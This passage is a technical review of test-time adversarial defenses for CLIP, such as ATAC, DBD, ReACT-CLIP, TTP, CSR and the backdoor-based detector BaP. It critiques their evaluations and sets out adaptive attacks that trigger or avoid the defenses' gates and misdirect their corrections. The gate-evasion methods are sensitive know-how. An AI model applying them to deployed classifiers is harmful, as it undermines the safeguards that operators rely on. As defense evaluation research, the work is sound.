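(1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ · g = ( (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ ) · g

Averaging the scores of the views gives the same result as scoring their average embedding. When TTE corrects a wrong answer, it does so by moving the attacked image's embedding toward those of its crops and flips.

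## Can the embedding be corrected directly?

Several recent defenses move an attacked image's embedding past the average embedding of its altered copies. Rotating, cropping or adding noise to an attacked image weakens the perturbation and shifts the embedding in much the same direction each time. The embeddings of a clean image's copies scatter more. If the shared direction of an attacked image's shifts points toward the clean embedding, moving further along it should undo more of the attack.

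### Moving past the average

Let f₀ be the embedding of the incoming image and f̄ the average embedding of its altered copies. The corrected embedding is

f̂ = f₀ + λ(f̄ − f₀)

Setting λ = 0 gives plain CLIP, λ = 1 gives the average, and larger values move the embedding beyond the average.

The same formula applies to the difference between two class scores, because CLIP compares the embedding with fixed text embeddings. Rescaling f̂ afterwards doesn't change which class has the highest score. The table gives the cat score minus the dog score for a hypothetical picture of a cat, so a negative number means "dog".

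| Image | The image itself | Average of its copies | Corrected, λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attack on plain CLIP | −5 | −1 | 5 |
| Attack on the correction | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

After the attack on plain CLIP, even the average of the copies favors "dog", but less strongly than the attacked image does, so the correction still gives "cat". The correction also works better against a stronger attack. If the attack doubles both differences to −10 and −2, the corrected value rises from 5 to 10.

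Rearranging the formula shows why:

f̂ = λf̄ − (λ − 1)f₀

When λ is above 1, the embedding of the original image, f₀, has a negative weight. An attack on plain CLIP lowers the cat score of f₀, which the correction then counts as evidence for "cat". An attacker who knows the formula can instead raise that score so that it counts against "cat". In the last row of the table, plain CLIP and the average both still give "cat", but the corrected embedding gives "dog". The attacker can also look for a perturbation that still works after every alteration. If the image and all its copies score −1, there is no drift, and the corrected score is −1 for any λ.

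When the attacker ignores the defense, the drift points roughly from the attacked embedding toward the clean one. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, not the group behind CLBP) reports an average cosine similarity between those two directions of 0.94 to 0.96 on five datasets, after 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 on plain CLIP. The paper's method, directional bias-guided defense (DBD), gave almost no protection with λ = 0. Its average robust accuracy over 15 datasets was 34.8% with λ = 1 and 92.1% with λ = 2.5.

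### ATAC

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, make five copies of each image: its mirror image and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions. For each copy they compute a drift vector dᵢ = f₀ − fᵢ, and they average these to get d̄. A consistency score then measures how well the drifts agree:

τ = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, d̄)

If τ is above 0.85, ATAC treats the image as attacked and replaces its embedding with

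f* = f₀ + αd̄, with α = 7

Otherwise it leaves the embedding alone.

As printed, this formula has the wrong sign. Since dᵢ points from the copy to the image, adding d̄ moves the embedding away from the copies. In the cat example, that would turn −5 into −33, while moving toward the copies gives +23. The reported scores make sense only if the program moves the embedding toward the copies, so the printed sign is probably a misprint.

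The threshold is high because all the drift vectors share an endpoint, f₀, which makes them similar even without an attack. If a clean image's embedding were another random draw around the same center as its five copies, the expected score would be about 0.77. That fits Su and Balogh's finding that clean accuracy collapses when the threshold is 0.7 or lower. Raising α above 3 makes little difference, since it only brings the embedding's direction closer to that of the drift.

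These are average accuracies in percent over 13 datasets, with ten steps of PGD at 4/255 computed on plain CLIP:

| Defense | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.57 | 0.11 |
| TTE | 62.96 | 8.63 |
| TTC | 58.65 | 19.74 |
| R-TPT | 60.37 | 33.05 |
| ATAC | 60.20 | 80.94 |

ATAC is also fast. It took 18 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 4 for plain CLIP and 916 for R-TPT.

ATAC scores 20 points higher on attacked images than on clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photo was taken, it scores 16.45% on clean images and 65.55% under attack. Its average score also rises with the attack budget, from 59.99% at 1/255 to 80.94% at 4/255.

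Su and Balogh also tested a budget of 127.5/255, half the range of a pixel value. ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.36% at 4/255 to 88.74%, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 98.25%. True robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10% at this budget, because an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray. ATAC involves no randomness, so it would assign all of these gray pictures the same label, which is right for only one image in ten. The reported figure is at least 88 points too high because the attack targeted a system other than the defended one.

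Su and Balogh explain the high scores by the attack's objective. PGD pushes the embedding away from the true class, so the perturbation carries information about what that class is, and ATAC reads it by reversing the push. To test this, they ran attacks that contain less of this information, on the same six datasets and again without taking ATAC into account:

| Attack on plain CLIP at 4/255 | ATAC's robust accuracy |
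|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 81.36% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong answer | 54.13% |
| PGD that only moves the embedding, without labels | 37.51% |
| PGD toward a chosen wrong class | 35.44% |

An attack aimed at a particular wrong class cuts ATAC's robust accuracy by more than half, even if the attacker doesn't know there is a defense.

### Adaptive attacks on ATAC and TTC

Su and Balogh also designed two attacks for an opponent who knows every part of ATAC. Both target the gate as well as the classification. The gate is a hard threshold without a useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth switch, where σ is the sigmoid function:

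g = σ( 40 · (τ − 0.85) )

- **Lure** maximizes the classification loss of the corrected embedding plus τ. It tries to trigger the correction and make it lead to a wrong class.
- **Avoid** maximizes plain CLIP's loss minus τ. It tries to fool CLIP while keeping the correction switched off.

They built the same pair of attacks for TTC. Xing and colleagues had described this adaptive test but given no results. TTC counterattacks when noise moves an embedding unusually little, so here Lure reduces that movement and Avoid increases it. All attacks take ten steps at 4/255. "Unaware" is the ordinary PGD attack on plain CLIP, and scores are robust accuracies in percent.

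| Dataset | ATAC, unaware | ATAC, Lure | ATAC, Avoid | TTC, unaware | TTC, Lure | TTC, Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.27 | 5.83 | 11.25 | 9.06 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Caltech256 | 90.86 | 15.83 | 47.50 | 27.25 | 4.58 | 8.75 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.46 | 10.83 | 45.83 | 24.64 | 0.00 | 1.67 |
| Stanford Cars | 70.80 | 4.17 | 18.33 | 12.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EuroSAT | 66.57 | 6.25 | 9.17 | 13.57 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
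| DTD (textures) | 76.06 | 3.33 | 15.42 | 11.40 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Average | 79.67 | 7.71 | 24.58 | 16.46 | 1.11 | 2.43 |
| Average drop in points | – | 71.96 | 55.09 | – | 15.35 | 14.03 |
| Attack time per image in seconds | – | 0.651 | 0.653 | – | 0.145 | 0.115 |

(The averages and drops follow from the rows above them. The paper prints slightly different ones, such as 7.21% for ATAC under Lure.)

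Every adaptive score is a multiple of 1/240, which suggests that each adaptive test used 240 images per dataset. The unaware scores come from much larger test sets, but a sample of 240 is enough to establish a drop of 72 points.

The Lure attack on ATAC meets most of the usual requirements for an adaptive attack. It targets the whole system, which is differentiable throughout, and its loss includes the gate. It needs no EOT because ATAC always uses the same mirror image and rotations. But it runs for only ten steps and uses a single fixed weight for the gate term, so more steps, restarts or a different loss might push accuracy below 7.71%.

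Avoid is a weaker test. Su and Balogh point out that its two goals conflict, because raising plain CLIP's loss produces the consistent drift that triggers the correction. The weighting probably makes this worse. Cross-entropy can exceed 10 on a confidently misclassified image, while τ can change by less than 1, so the attack may have done little to lower τ. A fairer version would stop raising the loss once CLIP gives a wrong answer and use the remaining steps to lower τ.

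The attacks on TTC take more shortcuts. They simulate one counterattack step with a counter-budget of 2/255, whereas the defense used five steps and 4/255 in the unaware test. They average 40 noise draws to estimate whether TTC will counterattack, but use only one random starting point for the counterattack. Because the counterattack moves by the sign of its gradient, the attacker also gets little usable gradient through it. If the adaptive test ran TTC with the smaller counter-budget, the full version might keep slightly more accuracy. Otherwise, a better attack could only lower the scores, which are already close to zero.

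Su and Balogh call the robustness that ATAC keeps "nontrivial". Two adversarially fine-tuned encoders kept about as much on the same six datasets under ten steps of PGD, with TeCoA averaging 6.8% and PMG-AFT 7.6%. ATAC's clean accuracy on those datasets is 57%, compared with 33% and 34% for the fine-tuned encoders. Higher clean accuracy at similar robustness would be a real advantage over these weak baselines if Lure is close to the best possible attack, but ten steps aren't enough to establish that.

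They also count the longer attack time in ATAC's favor, but at 0.65 seconds per image, an attacker can process 1,000 images in about 11 minutes. The times also don't match the printed algorithms. Each step of the attack on ATAC needs six encodings, compared with more than 40 for TTC, yet the attack on ATAC took more than four times as long.

### AOM and ReACT-CLIP

The copies don't have to be rotations or crops. AOM, a defense by Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, uses Gaussian noise. It averages the embeddings of M noisy copies into an anchor and moves the original embedding toward the anchor or past it:

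f̂ = f₀ + α( (1/M) Σᵢ f(x + σηᵢ) − f₀ )

Here ηᵢ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, σ sets its strength, and α corresponds to λ. Tong and colleagues reported that robust accuracy rose by an average of 9.77% on 16 datasets.

*ReACT-CLIP* re-tested AOM with σ = 0.1 and α = 1.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this σ is about 25/255, far stronger than the 4/255 noise that barely helped in TTC's experiments. AOM corrects every image, attacked or not, so clean accuracy on 12 datasets fell from 66.52% to 50.60%. A later version, Defend-CLIP, adds a gate and keeps clean accuracy at 62.70%.

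Both use the same noise strength for every image, although the best strength depends on the attack. Weak attacks call for little noise and strong ones for more, and a defender doesn't know which to expect. *ReACT-CLIP* therefore proposes estimating the strength from the image itself:

1. Add weak noise (σ = 0.02) to one copy and stronger noise (σ = 0.05) to another. Measure how far each moves the embedding, which gives d_low and d_high.
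2. Compute the relative increase, r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low.
3. Build the anchor from ten copies with noise of strength σ = 0.03 + 0.042r.
4. Compare the class probabilities of the image with those of a slightly altered copy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence J measures how much they differ.
5. If r + J is at least 0.7, move the embedding with α = 2. Otherwise leave it alone.

Suppose the two noise levels move a clean image's embedding by 0.2 and 0.3, so r is 0.5. If J is 0.05, r + J is 0.55 and the method makes no correction. An attacked image's embedding might move by 0.1 and 0.4, so r is 3. The anchor then uses noise of strength 0.156, and the method corrects the embedding. The method relies on the attacked image's false stability, which disappears under stronger noise.

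The constants 0.03 and 0.042 come from PGD attacks on Caltech256, which is also one of the 12 test datasets. The table shows average accuracies in percent under ten-step PGD:

| Defense | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOM | 50.60 | 55.86 | 49.62 | 30.83 | 13.33 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.70 | 47.42 | 46.85 | 28.14 | 10.64 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

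Adapting the noise accounts for nearly all of the gain at large attack budgets. Adding adaptive noise and the larger α to Defend-CLIP raised accuracy at 16/255 from 10.64% to 60.50%. Including J in the gate mainly helped on clean images, where accuracy rose from 62.52% to 65.38%.

The evaluation attacks only images that plain CLIP classifies correctly, so the defense's accuracy isn't inflated by label leakage, in which an attack on a misclassified image reveals its true class. But the attacks still aren't designed to account for the defense, and the paper lists no adaptive attack among its additional tests. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy also hardly changes as the perturbation size grows from 1/255 to 16/255, a common warning sign that an evaluation overstates robustness.

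As with ATAC, an adaptive attack could try to avoid the correction or exploit it. To avoid it, the attacker needs an image that CLIP misclassifies and for which r + J stays below 0.7. With natural logarithms, J can never exceed 0.693, so an image whose embedding moves equally far under both noise levels always escapes correction, however much its class probabilities change. To exploit the correction, the attacker would maximize the loss of the corrected embedding. The attacker can also influence the correction's strength, because the noise strength depends on r. Either attack would need EOT, because 13 of the 14 encodings per image involve random changes. It would also need a smooth replacement for the hard gate, like the one in Lure.

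### DBD with true labels and with CLIP's own answers

DBD uses a wider range of copies than the other defenses. For each image it makes 31 copies: 16 random crops and flips, six with Gaussian noise, three with fewer color levels, three with JPEG compression and three with blurring or similar filters. It keeps the 16 on which CLIP is most confident. Like ATAC, it then measures how consistently they drift, which Liu and colleagues call the DB-score. If the score is above 0.8, DBD moves the embedding with λ = 2.5. Below that, it still moves the embedding, but only to the plain average (λ = 1), so clean images also benefit from several views.

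In the main tests, with ViT-B/16 on ten datasets, DBD's accuracy averages 93.8% under attack and 67.8% on clean images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often mislabel, its accuracy is 98.9% under attack and 52.1% on clean images.

These attacks use the true label of every image, even when CLIP had already misclassified it. Pushing such an image away from its true class gives the defense a direction to reverse, and the reversal can produce a correct answer that CLIP didn't give for the original image. Across five datasets, Liu and colleagues found that DBD correctly classified between 85% and 96% of these initially misclassified images after the attack. A real attacker would have left them alone, since attacking them helped the classifier.

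They also ran PGD with pseudo-labels, which are CLIP's own answers on the clean images. Reversing such an attack can restore CLIP's original answer but doesn't point to the true class when that answer was wrong. The table compares the two kinds of attack on the same six datasets, in percent:

| Encoder | Plain CLIP, clean | DBD, true labels | DBD, pseudo-labels | R-TPT, true labels | R-TPT, pseudo-labels |
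|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.3 | 85.6 | 59.8 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 63.5 | 89.5 | 62.5 | 43.1 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.5 | 92.4 | 66.8 | 48.2 | 51.3 |

With pseudo-labels, DBD loses about 26 points and ends up just below CLIP's clean accuracy, while R-TPT does slightly better than before. The pseudo-label scores are the meaningful ones, and they are still very high against an attacker who doesn't know about DBD. The attack budget is uncertain because the paper reports the same ViT-B/16 scores once for 4/255 and once for 1/255.

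In some tests, DBD's settings also depended on the attack, which a defender wouldn't know in advance. Liu and colleagues lowered the DB-score threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 for attacks other than PGD, and doubled λ to 5 against a one-step attack.

### When the attacker knows about DBD

For their adaptive test, Liu and colleagues attacked the full DBD pipeline on Caltech101 using EOT and BPDA, with the identity function as the substitute in BPDA's backward pass. The table shows accuracy in percent. The unaware attacks are from the main tests and use true labels.

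| Encoder and attack | DBD, unaware attack | DBD, adaptive attack | Plain CLIP on the adaptive images | Plain CLIP, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 10 steps at 1/255 | 98.7 | 50.79 | 84.26 | 89.1 |
| ViT-B/16, 100 steps at 4/255 | 99.4 | 1.29 | 81.05 | 94.2 |

The paper doesn't give the number of EOT draws. This hardly matters for the test at 4/255, since an attack that cuts the score to 1.29% has succeeded however many draws it used. The 50.79% at 1/255 is much less certain, because ten steps are few for a defense with 22 random copies per image, and more steps or draws might lower it considerably. The two tests also differ in encoder, budget and number of steps, so they don't show whether DBD resists small perturbations better.

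Liu and colleagues note that the adaptive images do much less harm to plain CLIP than ordinary attacks do, and suggest that the attack has overfitted to the defense. This result is expected from the formula. With λ = 2.5, the image's own embedding has a weight of −1.5, so one way to fool DBD is to keep that embedding close to the right class while pushing the copies away. Leaving plain CLIP correct doesn't weaken the attack, because DBD gives the answer. Most of these errors come from the defense, since plain CLIP would have classified 81% of the images correctly.

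It could help a defender who compares DBD's answer with plain CLIP's and treats disagreement as suspicious. But ordinary attacks also cause disagreements, and an attacker who expects the comparison can add plain CLIP's loss to the objective. A perturbation that shifts the image and its copies equally would fool both DBD and plain CLIP.

Liu and colleagues also claim that adaptive attacks remain detectable. Under the 100-step attack, the average DB-score was 0.89, and about 81% of the images scored above the 0.8 threshold. They conclude that an attacker can turn the drift in a wrong direction but can't eliminate it.

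The test doesn't support that conclusion, because the attack as described has no term that lowers the DB-score. The attack may even have favored high scores, since DBD moves the embedding two and a half times as far when the score is above the threshold, and a larger correction does more damage when it is misdirected. Even so, the remaining 19% of the images scored below the threshold, and DBD must have misclassified nearly all of them, because it got only 1.29% of all images right. Testing whether the drift is unavoidable would require an attack that maximizes DBD's loss while penalizing a high DB-score, with the penalty's weight tuned to maximize the number of images that are both misclassified and below the threshold.

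## Can attacked images be told from clean ones?

DBD, ATAC and TTC all check how suspicious an image looks and treat it accordingly. This check protects accuracy on clean images but gives the attacker another target. Three recent defenses have checks that seem far more reliable than TTC's. One compares the image with a padded copy, another compares it with a blurred copy, and the third uses a signal from inside the encoder.

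### Padding the image

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *TTP*, put a plain border around the image and compare the embeddings with and without it:

s = cos( f(x), f(pad(x)) )

If s is above 0.8, test-time padding (TTP) treats the image as clean, and CLIP classifies it as usual. The border barely changes the embedding of a clean image but moves that of an attacked one much further. Li and colleagues attribute this to attention, the weight the encoder gives to each part of the picture. An attack draws attention away from the object, and padding partly restores it. A simpler reason may be that padding misaligns the perturbation, just as cropping does, because the encoder takes inputs of a fixed size and the picture presumably has to shrink or shift to make room for the border.

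With ViT-B/32 and attacks at 4/255, the gate was right on 98.5% of images with a black border and 98.7% with a white one, averaged over eight datasets. A border of random pixels lowered accuracy to 95.8%. In the same test, the accuracy of TTC's gate, which thresholds τ, varied widely between datasets and encoders. These percentages don't separate missed attacks from false alarms, and they cover only one attack budget. Weaker attacks may be harder to detect, since *ReACT-CLIP* found that clean and weakly attacked images overlap when a gate relies on how far noise moves the embedding.

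For a flagged image, TTP pads the most confident altered views and tunes the border's pixel values with a single gradient step, much as R-TPT tunes the prompt. Its prediction is a weighted average over the views, with more weight on those whose embeddings are close to the padded input's and far from the unpadded input's. On ViT-B/16, robust accuracy was 38.0% with an untrained border, 40.8% after the gradient step and 42.9% with the weights added.

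### Blurring the image

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced a defense called CSR. It compares the image with a blurred copy:

C(x) = cos( f(x), f(blur(x)) )

Blurring removes high frequencies, and CSR flags the image if C(x) is below 0.85. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, the area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.95 on all 15 datasets, and mostly between 0.98 and 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, but it doesn't give the number of false alarms. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 would catch about 90% of attacks when it falsely flags 5% of clean images, 72% when it flags 1%, and 43% when it flags 0.1%.

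The paper attributes the gate's success to a special weakness of CLIP in the middle and high frequencies. Its evidence is that these bands hold 89% to 90% of the attack gradient's energy for three encoders and 95% for a fourth, which takes larger images of 336 × 336 pixels. But most frequencies belong to these bands. The paper doesn't state where the low band ends in this measurement. If it ends at 40, the radius of CSR's blur filter, it contains about 5,000 of the 50,176 frequencies in a 224 × 224 image, or 10%, and 4.5% of those in the larger images. A gradient spread evenly over all frequencies would then have 90% and 95.5% of its energy in the middle and high bands, almost exactly the reported values. Blurring would remove most of an evenly spread perturbation and keep most of a photograph, so the gate can work without any special weakness in CLIP.

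For flagged images, CSR searches for a correction δ of up to 4/255 that maximizes

cos( f(x + δ), f(blur(x)) ) − cos( f(x + δ), f(x) )

The first term pulls the embedding toward the blurred copy, a target that TTC lacks. The second pushes it away from its starting point, much as TTC does. CSR runs three steps and keeps the best result. On the six datasets of general objects, robust accuracy at 1/255 was 44.7% with only the push, 51.6% with only the pull and 69.8% with both.

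The pull helps only if the blurred copy is closer to the right class. The paper tests an attack that shifts the colors of the whole picture. These shifts can exceed a few intensity steps per pixel, and they survive blurring. CSR kept 3.7% accuracy against this attack, compared with 2.2% for plain CLIP. Against an attack confined to a small patch in one corner, CSR kept 57.3%.

### A backdoor as an alarm

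A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it respond in a chosen way whenever an input contains a certain trigger. Attackers normally plant them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, plant one as an alarm. (The team overlaps with the one behind CSR, not with the one behind TAPT.) Their defense, BaP, does not leave CLIP's weights fixed. It changes one weight matrix W in the sixth layer of the image encoder, without any training:

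1. Run clean ImageNet images through the encoder and record h, the vector of activations that W receives. Find the directions in which h varies least.
2. Attack 1,000 ImageNet images with PGD at 1/255 and compute the average shift in h. The part of this shift that lies in the quiet directions, scaled to a fixed length, is the trigger t.
3. Choose an output direction y that clean images hardly use. BaP derives it from the text embedding of "a white teapot".
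4. Replace W by W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖², so that an activation along t produces an extra output along y.

The alarm score is the output along y. If ŷ and t̂ are y and t scaled to length one, it equals

p(x) = ŷ · W′h = ŷ · Wh + (‖y‖/‖t‖) (t̂ · h)

At the default settings, ‖y‖/‖t‖ is 8, so the edit multiplies the trigger component of h by 8. BaP flags images that score at least 1.93.

Detection doesn't need the edit. The activations h in the formula come from earlier parts of the encoder, which the edit doesn't change, so a defender could compute the same weighted sum of h with unmodified CLIP. The backdoor is in effect a linear detector, which fits the finding that prompts for a sports car, a chair and a cat gave practically the same accuracy as the teapot prompt.

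Wang and colleagues describe the detection AUC as consistently high across encoders and attacks. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean ImageNet images, so 5% of those images trigger false alarms. At that rate, corrections could lower clean accuracy by at most 5 points. On ViT-B/16, it fell by 6.4 points on Stanford Cars and 5.5 on Oxford Pets, so either false alarms are more common on those datasets or the edit itself changes some answers.

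BaP's correction takes two steps away from the current embedding, as in TTC, and one step toward activations typical of clean images. Without the two TTC-like steps, average robust accuracy falls from 52.3% to 22.3%. TTC scored 24.5% in the same comparison, so better detection may account for much of BaP's advantage.

### Clean and robust accuracy

The table shows average accuracies in percent. The TTP tests used 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 on eight datasets, and the other tests used ten steps at 1/255 on 16 datasets, so TTP's scores aren't comparable with the rest.

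| Defense | Encoder | Plain CLIP, clean | Defended, clean | Defended, robust | R-TPT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | ViT-B/32 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
| TTP | ViT-B/16 | 61.4 | 61.2 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| TTP | ViT-L/14 | 69.1 | 68.9 | 51.6 | 49.6 |
| CSR | ViT-B/32 | 60.5 | 60.1 | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| CSR | ViT-B/16 | 63.6 | 62.9 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
| CSR | ViT-L/14 | 69.8 | 68.6 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
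| BaP | ViT-B/32 | 60.5 | 57.9 | 49.2 | 37.6 |
| BaP | ViT-B/16 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 51.2 |
| BaP | ViT-L/14 | 68.9 | 67.5 | 54.9 | 60.4 |

All three defenses preserve clean accuracy well. BaP has the highest robust accuracy in its own ViT-B/16 comparison, but that comparison omits CSR, which scored 5.8 points higher in the same setting.

None of these attacks took the gate or the correction into account, and CSR's scores show it. On ViT-B/16, its robust accuracy rises from 58.1% at 1/255 to 64.4% under 50 steps of PGD at 4/255, which is above its clean accuracy of 62.9%. The paper acknowledges that attacked images can reveal information about the right class, which CSR then exploits. Under APGD at 4/255, CSR averages 52.4% and BaP 22.1%. (These averages weight the papers' four groups of datasets by size. The 66.4% that CSR's paper calls its average under this attack covers only the six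 general datasets.)

### When attacks are rare

Tests of detectors usually contain as many attacked images as clean ones. Suppose instead that attackers alter 1 image in 1,000, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks with 5% false alarms. Among 100,000 images, 100 are attacked and 99,900 are clean:

| | Attacked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

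Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged images, or 1.9%, are attacked. If TTP's 98.5% accuracy held for both attacked and clean images, the share would be 6%. A system that rejected flagged images would therefore mostly reject clean images from ordinary users. TTP, CSR and BaP correct flagged images instead, so a false alarm does harm only when the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Even this small harm can outweigh the benefit when attacks are rare. On ViT-B/16, CSR loses 0.7 points on clean images and gains 57.1 on attacked ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 1 image in 80. The break-even point is about 1 in 22 for BaP and about 1 in 200 for TTP, which loses less on clean images. But an attacker may choose the images on which a mistake does the most harm, so a defender could reasonably accept a slightly lower average accuracy.

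A gated defense runs faster when attacks are rare, because most images skip the correction. BaP takes 3.75 milliseconds for a clean image and 57.37 for an attacked one. Its reported average of 30.56 milliseconds assumes that half of all images are attacked. If 1 image in 1,000 were attacked and 5% of clean images were falsely flagged, the average would be about 6.4 milliseconds.

### The ten detectors of 2017

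Researchers tried detection long before CLIP, after most attempts to classify attacked images correctly had failed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some were networks trained to recognize attacked images, and others used statistical tests, blurring or randomness. Six did much worse than their designers had reported, even against an attack not designed to evade them. Against attacks that were designed to evade them, five of the ten gave no extra robustness, three gave only a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

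One of these attacks shows the method. The detector was a separate network with an output d, positive for images it considered attacked. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier by adding "attacked" as one more class, with the score

(d + 1) · (the highest ordinary class score)

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" 8 and "dog" 5. If d is 0.5, "attacked" scores 12 and wins, but if d is −0.25, it scores 6 and "cat" wins. To make this combined classifier answer "dog", an ordinary attack must also get past the detector.

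The detector caught 98% of attacked handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. But the combined attack succeeded on every image, with perturbations only 13% larger on average than those needed without a detector. On CIFAR-10, they were less than 5% larger.

Carlini and Wagner kept the combined score nearly linear so that neither goal would dominate the search, and they warn that the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much stronger than it is. They also attacked detectors with secret parameters by training a copy on similar data and transferring perturbations made against it. An attacker on TTP or CSR wouldn't need a copy, since both gates consist of CLIP's public weights, a fixed change to the image and a published threshold.

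### Passing the gate

Of the three CLIP papers, only BaP's reports an adaptive attack. It maximizes the classification loss of the edited model minus a penalty for triggering the alarm:

L(x′, c) − β · max(0, p(x′) − 1.93)

The penalty vanishes once the score is below the threshold, so the search can then concentrate on the wrong answer. The test used ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with ten steps at 1/255:

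| Weight of the penalty, β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy with BaP | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |

The best of these attacks removes almost a third of BaP's robust accuracy. The rise at β = 1 suggests that too heavy a penalty makes it harder to find a wrong answer. BaP's true robust accuracy is probably below 27.2%, because the attacks run for only ten steps and the table scores each β separately, whereas an attacker could try every β on each image and keep whichever works. The attacks also aim only to avoid detection, although triggering it and misdirecting the correction worked better against ATAC.

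Neither the TTP paper nor the CSR paper reports an attack on its gate, though the CSR paper argues that evasion would be difficult. Perturbations confined to low frequencies survive the blur, but they needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency ones did at 2/255. The paper also derives that the direction that fools CLIP opposes the direction that keeps the image consistent with its blurred copy. The two goals therefore conflict, but an attacker may still be able to meet both, because the gate doesn't require perfect consistency and the attacker doesn't have to give up high frequencies altogether.

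An attacker may be able to change CLIP's answer without triggering the gate. Take the picture of a cat with a similarity of 0.27 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog", and suppose the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, which puts them 0.63 apart. Changing the answer then requires moving the image embedding by at least 0.02/0.63, or 0.03, a turn of about 2°. CSR's threshold of 0.85 corresponds to 32°. If blurring turns the clean image's embedding by 20° and removes the perturbation completely, the attacked image and its blurred copy are at most 22° apart, and the image passes. Even overcoming a lead of 0.10 for "cat" would require a turn of only 9°. Ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss long after the answer has changed, which may be why its images are so easy to detect.

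An attacker may not be able to steer the embedding so precisely by changing pixels, but the experiment would be simple. Blurring and padding with a fixed border both have ordinary gradients, so the attack needs neither BPDA nor EOT to get past either gate. It would add a penalty whenever the similarity falls below the threshold, which would require about one extra encoding per step.

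## Why do published scores for the same defense disagree?

Published robust accuracies for TTC at a budget of 4/255 range from 0.3% to 31.3%, even though apparently none of the attacks were adapted to the defense. Much of this spread comes from different test conditions. Some scores are also too high because the attack revealed the right answer, or because guessing would have scored nearly as well.

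### TTC at 1/255

Xing and colleagues reported that TTC classified 38.41% of attacked and 49.39% of clean ImageNet images correctly. They almost certainly used the encoder ViT-B/32, because their scores for undefended CLIP match those that *ReACT-CLIP* gives for that encoder. Wang and colleagues, who introduced BaP, got only 24.6% and 44.0% for TTC with ViT-B/32. Their higher TTC scores, 35.8% and 54.7%, are for the much larger ViT-L/14, so they don't show that the two papers agree. The table shows TTC's accuracy in percent under ten-step PGD.

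| Source | Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Average, clean | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 49.39 | 38.41 | 81.18 | 28.75 | 59.75 | 39.17 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 44.0 | 24.6 | 87.6 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 30.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 40.9 | 27.8 | 90.0 | 28.2 | 55.0 | 24.5 |
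| Wang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 54.7 | 35.8 | 94.1 | 18.4 | 62.6 | 28.7 |
| *ReACT-CLIP* (12 datasets) | ViT-B/32 | – | – | 81.30 | 27.66 | 62.57 | 32.35 |

In the BaP tests, a larger encoder makes TTC more robust on ImageNet but less robust on CIFAR-10. The reason may be TTC's fixed threshold, since TTC treats an image as clean if noise moves its embedding farther than that threshold. If noise moves the embeddings of attacked CIFAR-10 images farther in a larger encoder, TTC mistakes more of them for clean images.

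The two papers with ViT-B/32 results for all 16 datasets report different scores even for CLIP without TTC. Undefended CLIP scores 52.02% on clean pictures of cars in one paper and 59.9% in the other. On satellite images, the scores are 42.59% and 34.2%. On attacked PCAM images, Xing and colleagues report 0.08% and Wang and colleagues report 24.8%, so the attacks differed in strength at least on that dataset. The prompts, the choice of images or the preprocessing could also differ.

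Preprocessing matters most for small images. Xing and colleagues found that preprocessing strongly affected fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and CLIP needs it enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. An attack on the enlarged image can use fine patterns that an attack on the original can't produce, so the same perturbation budget allows different attacks.

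*ReACT-CLIP* and Xing and colleagues report results for TTC under nearly identical conditions. Over the same 12 datasets, undefended CLIP averages 3.40% accuracy under attack in one paper and 3.42% in the other, but TTC averages 32.35% in *ReACT-CLIP* and 40.57% in Xing and colleagues' results. *ReACT-CLIP* doesn't attack images that CLIP already misclassifies, which may explain part of the gap. On STL10, this could account for at most 3.6 points of the 7.4-point gap, because CLIP misclassifies only 3.6% of those images.

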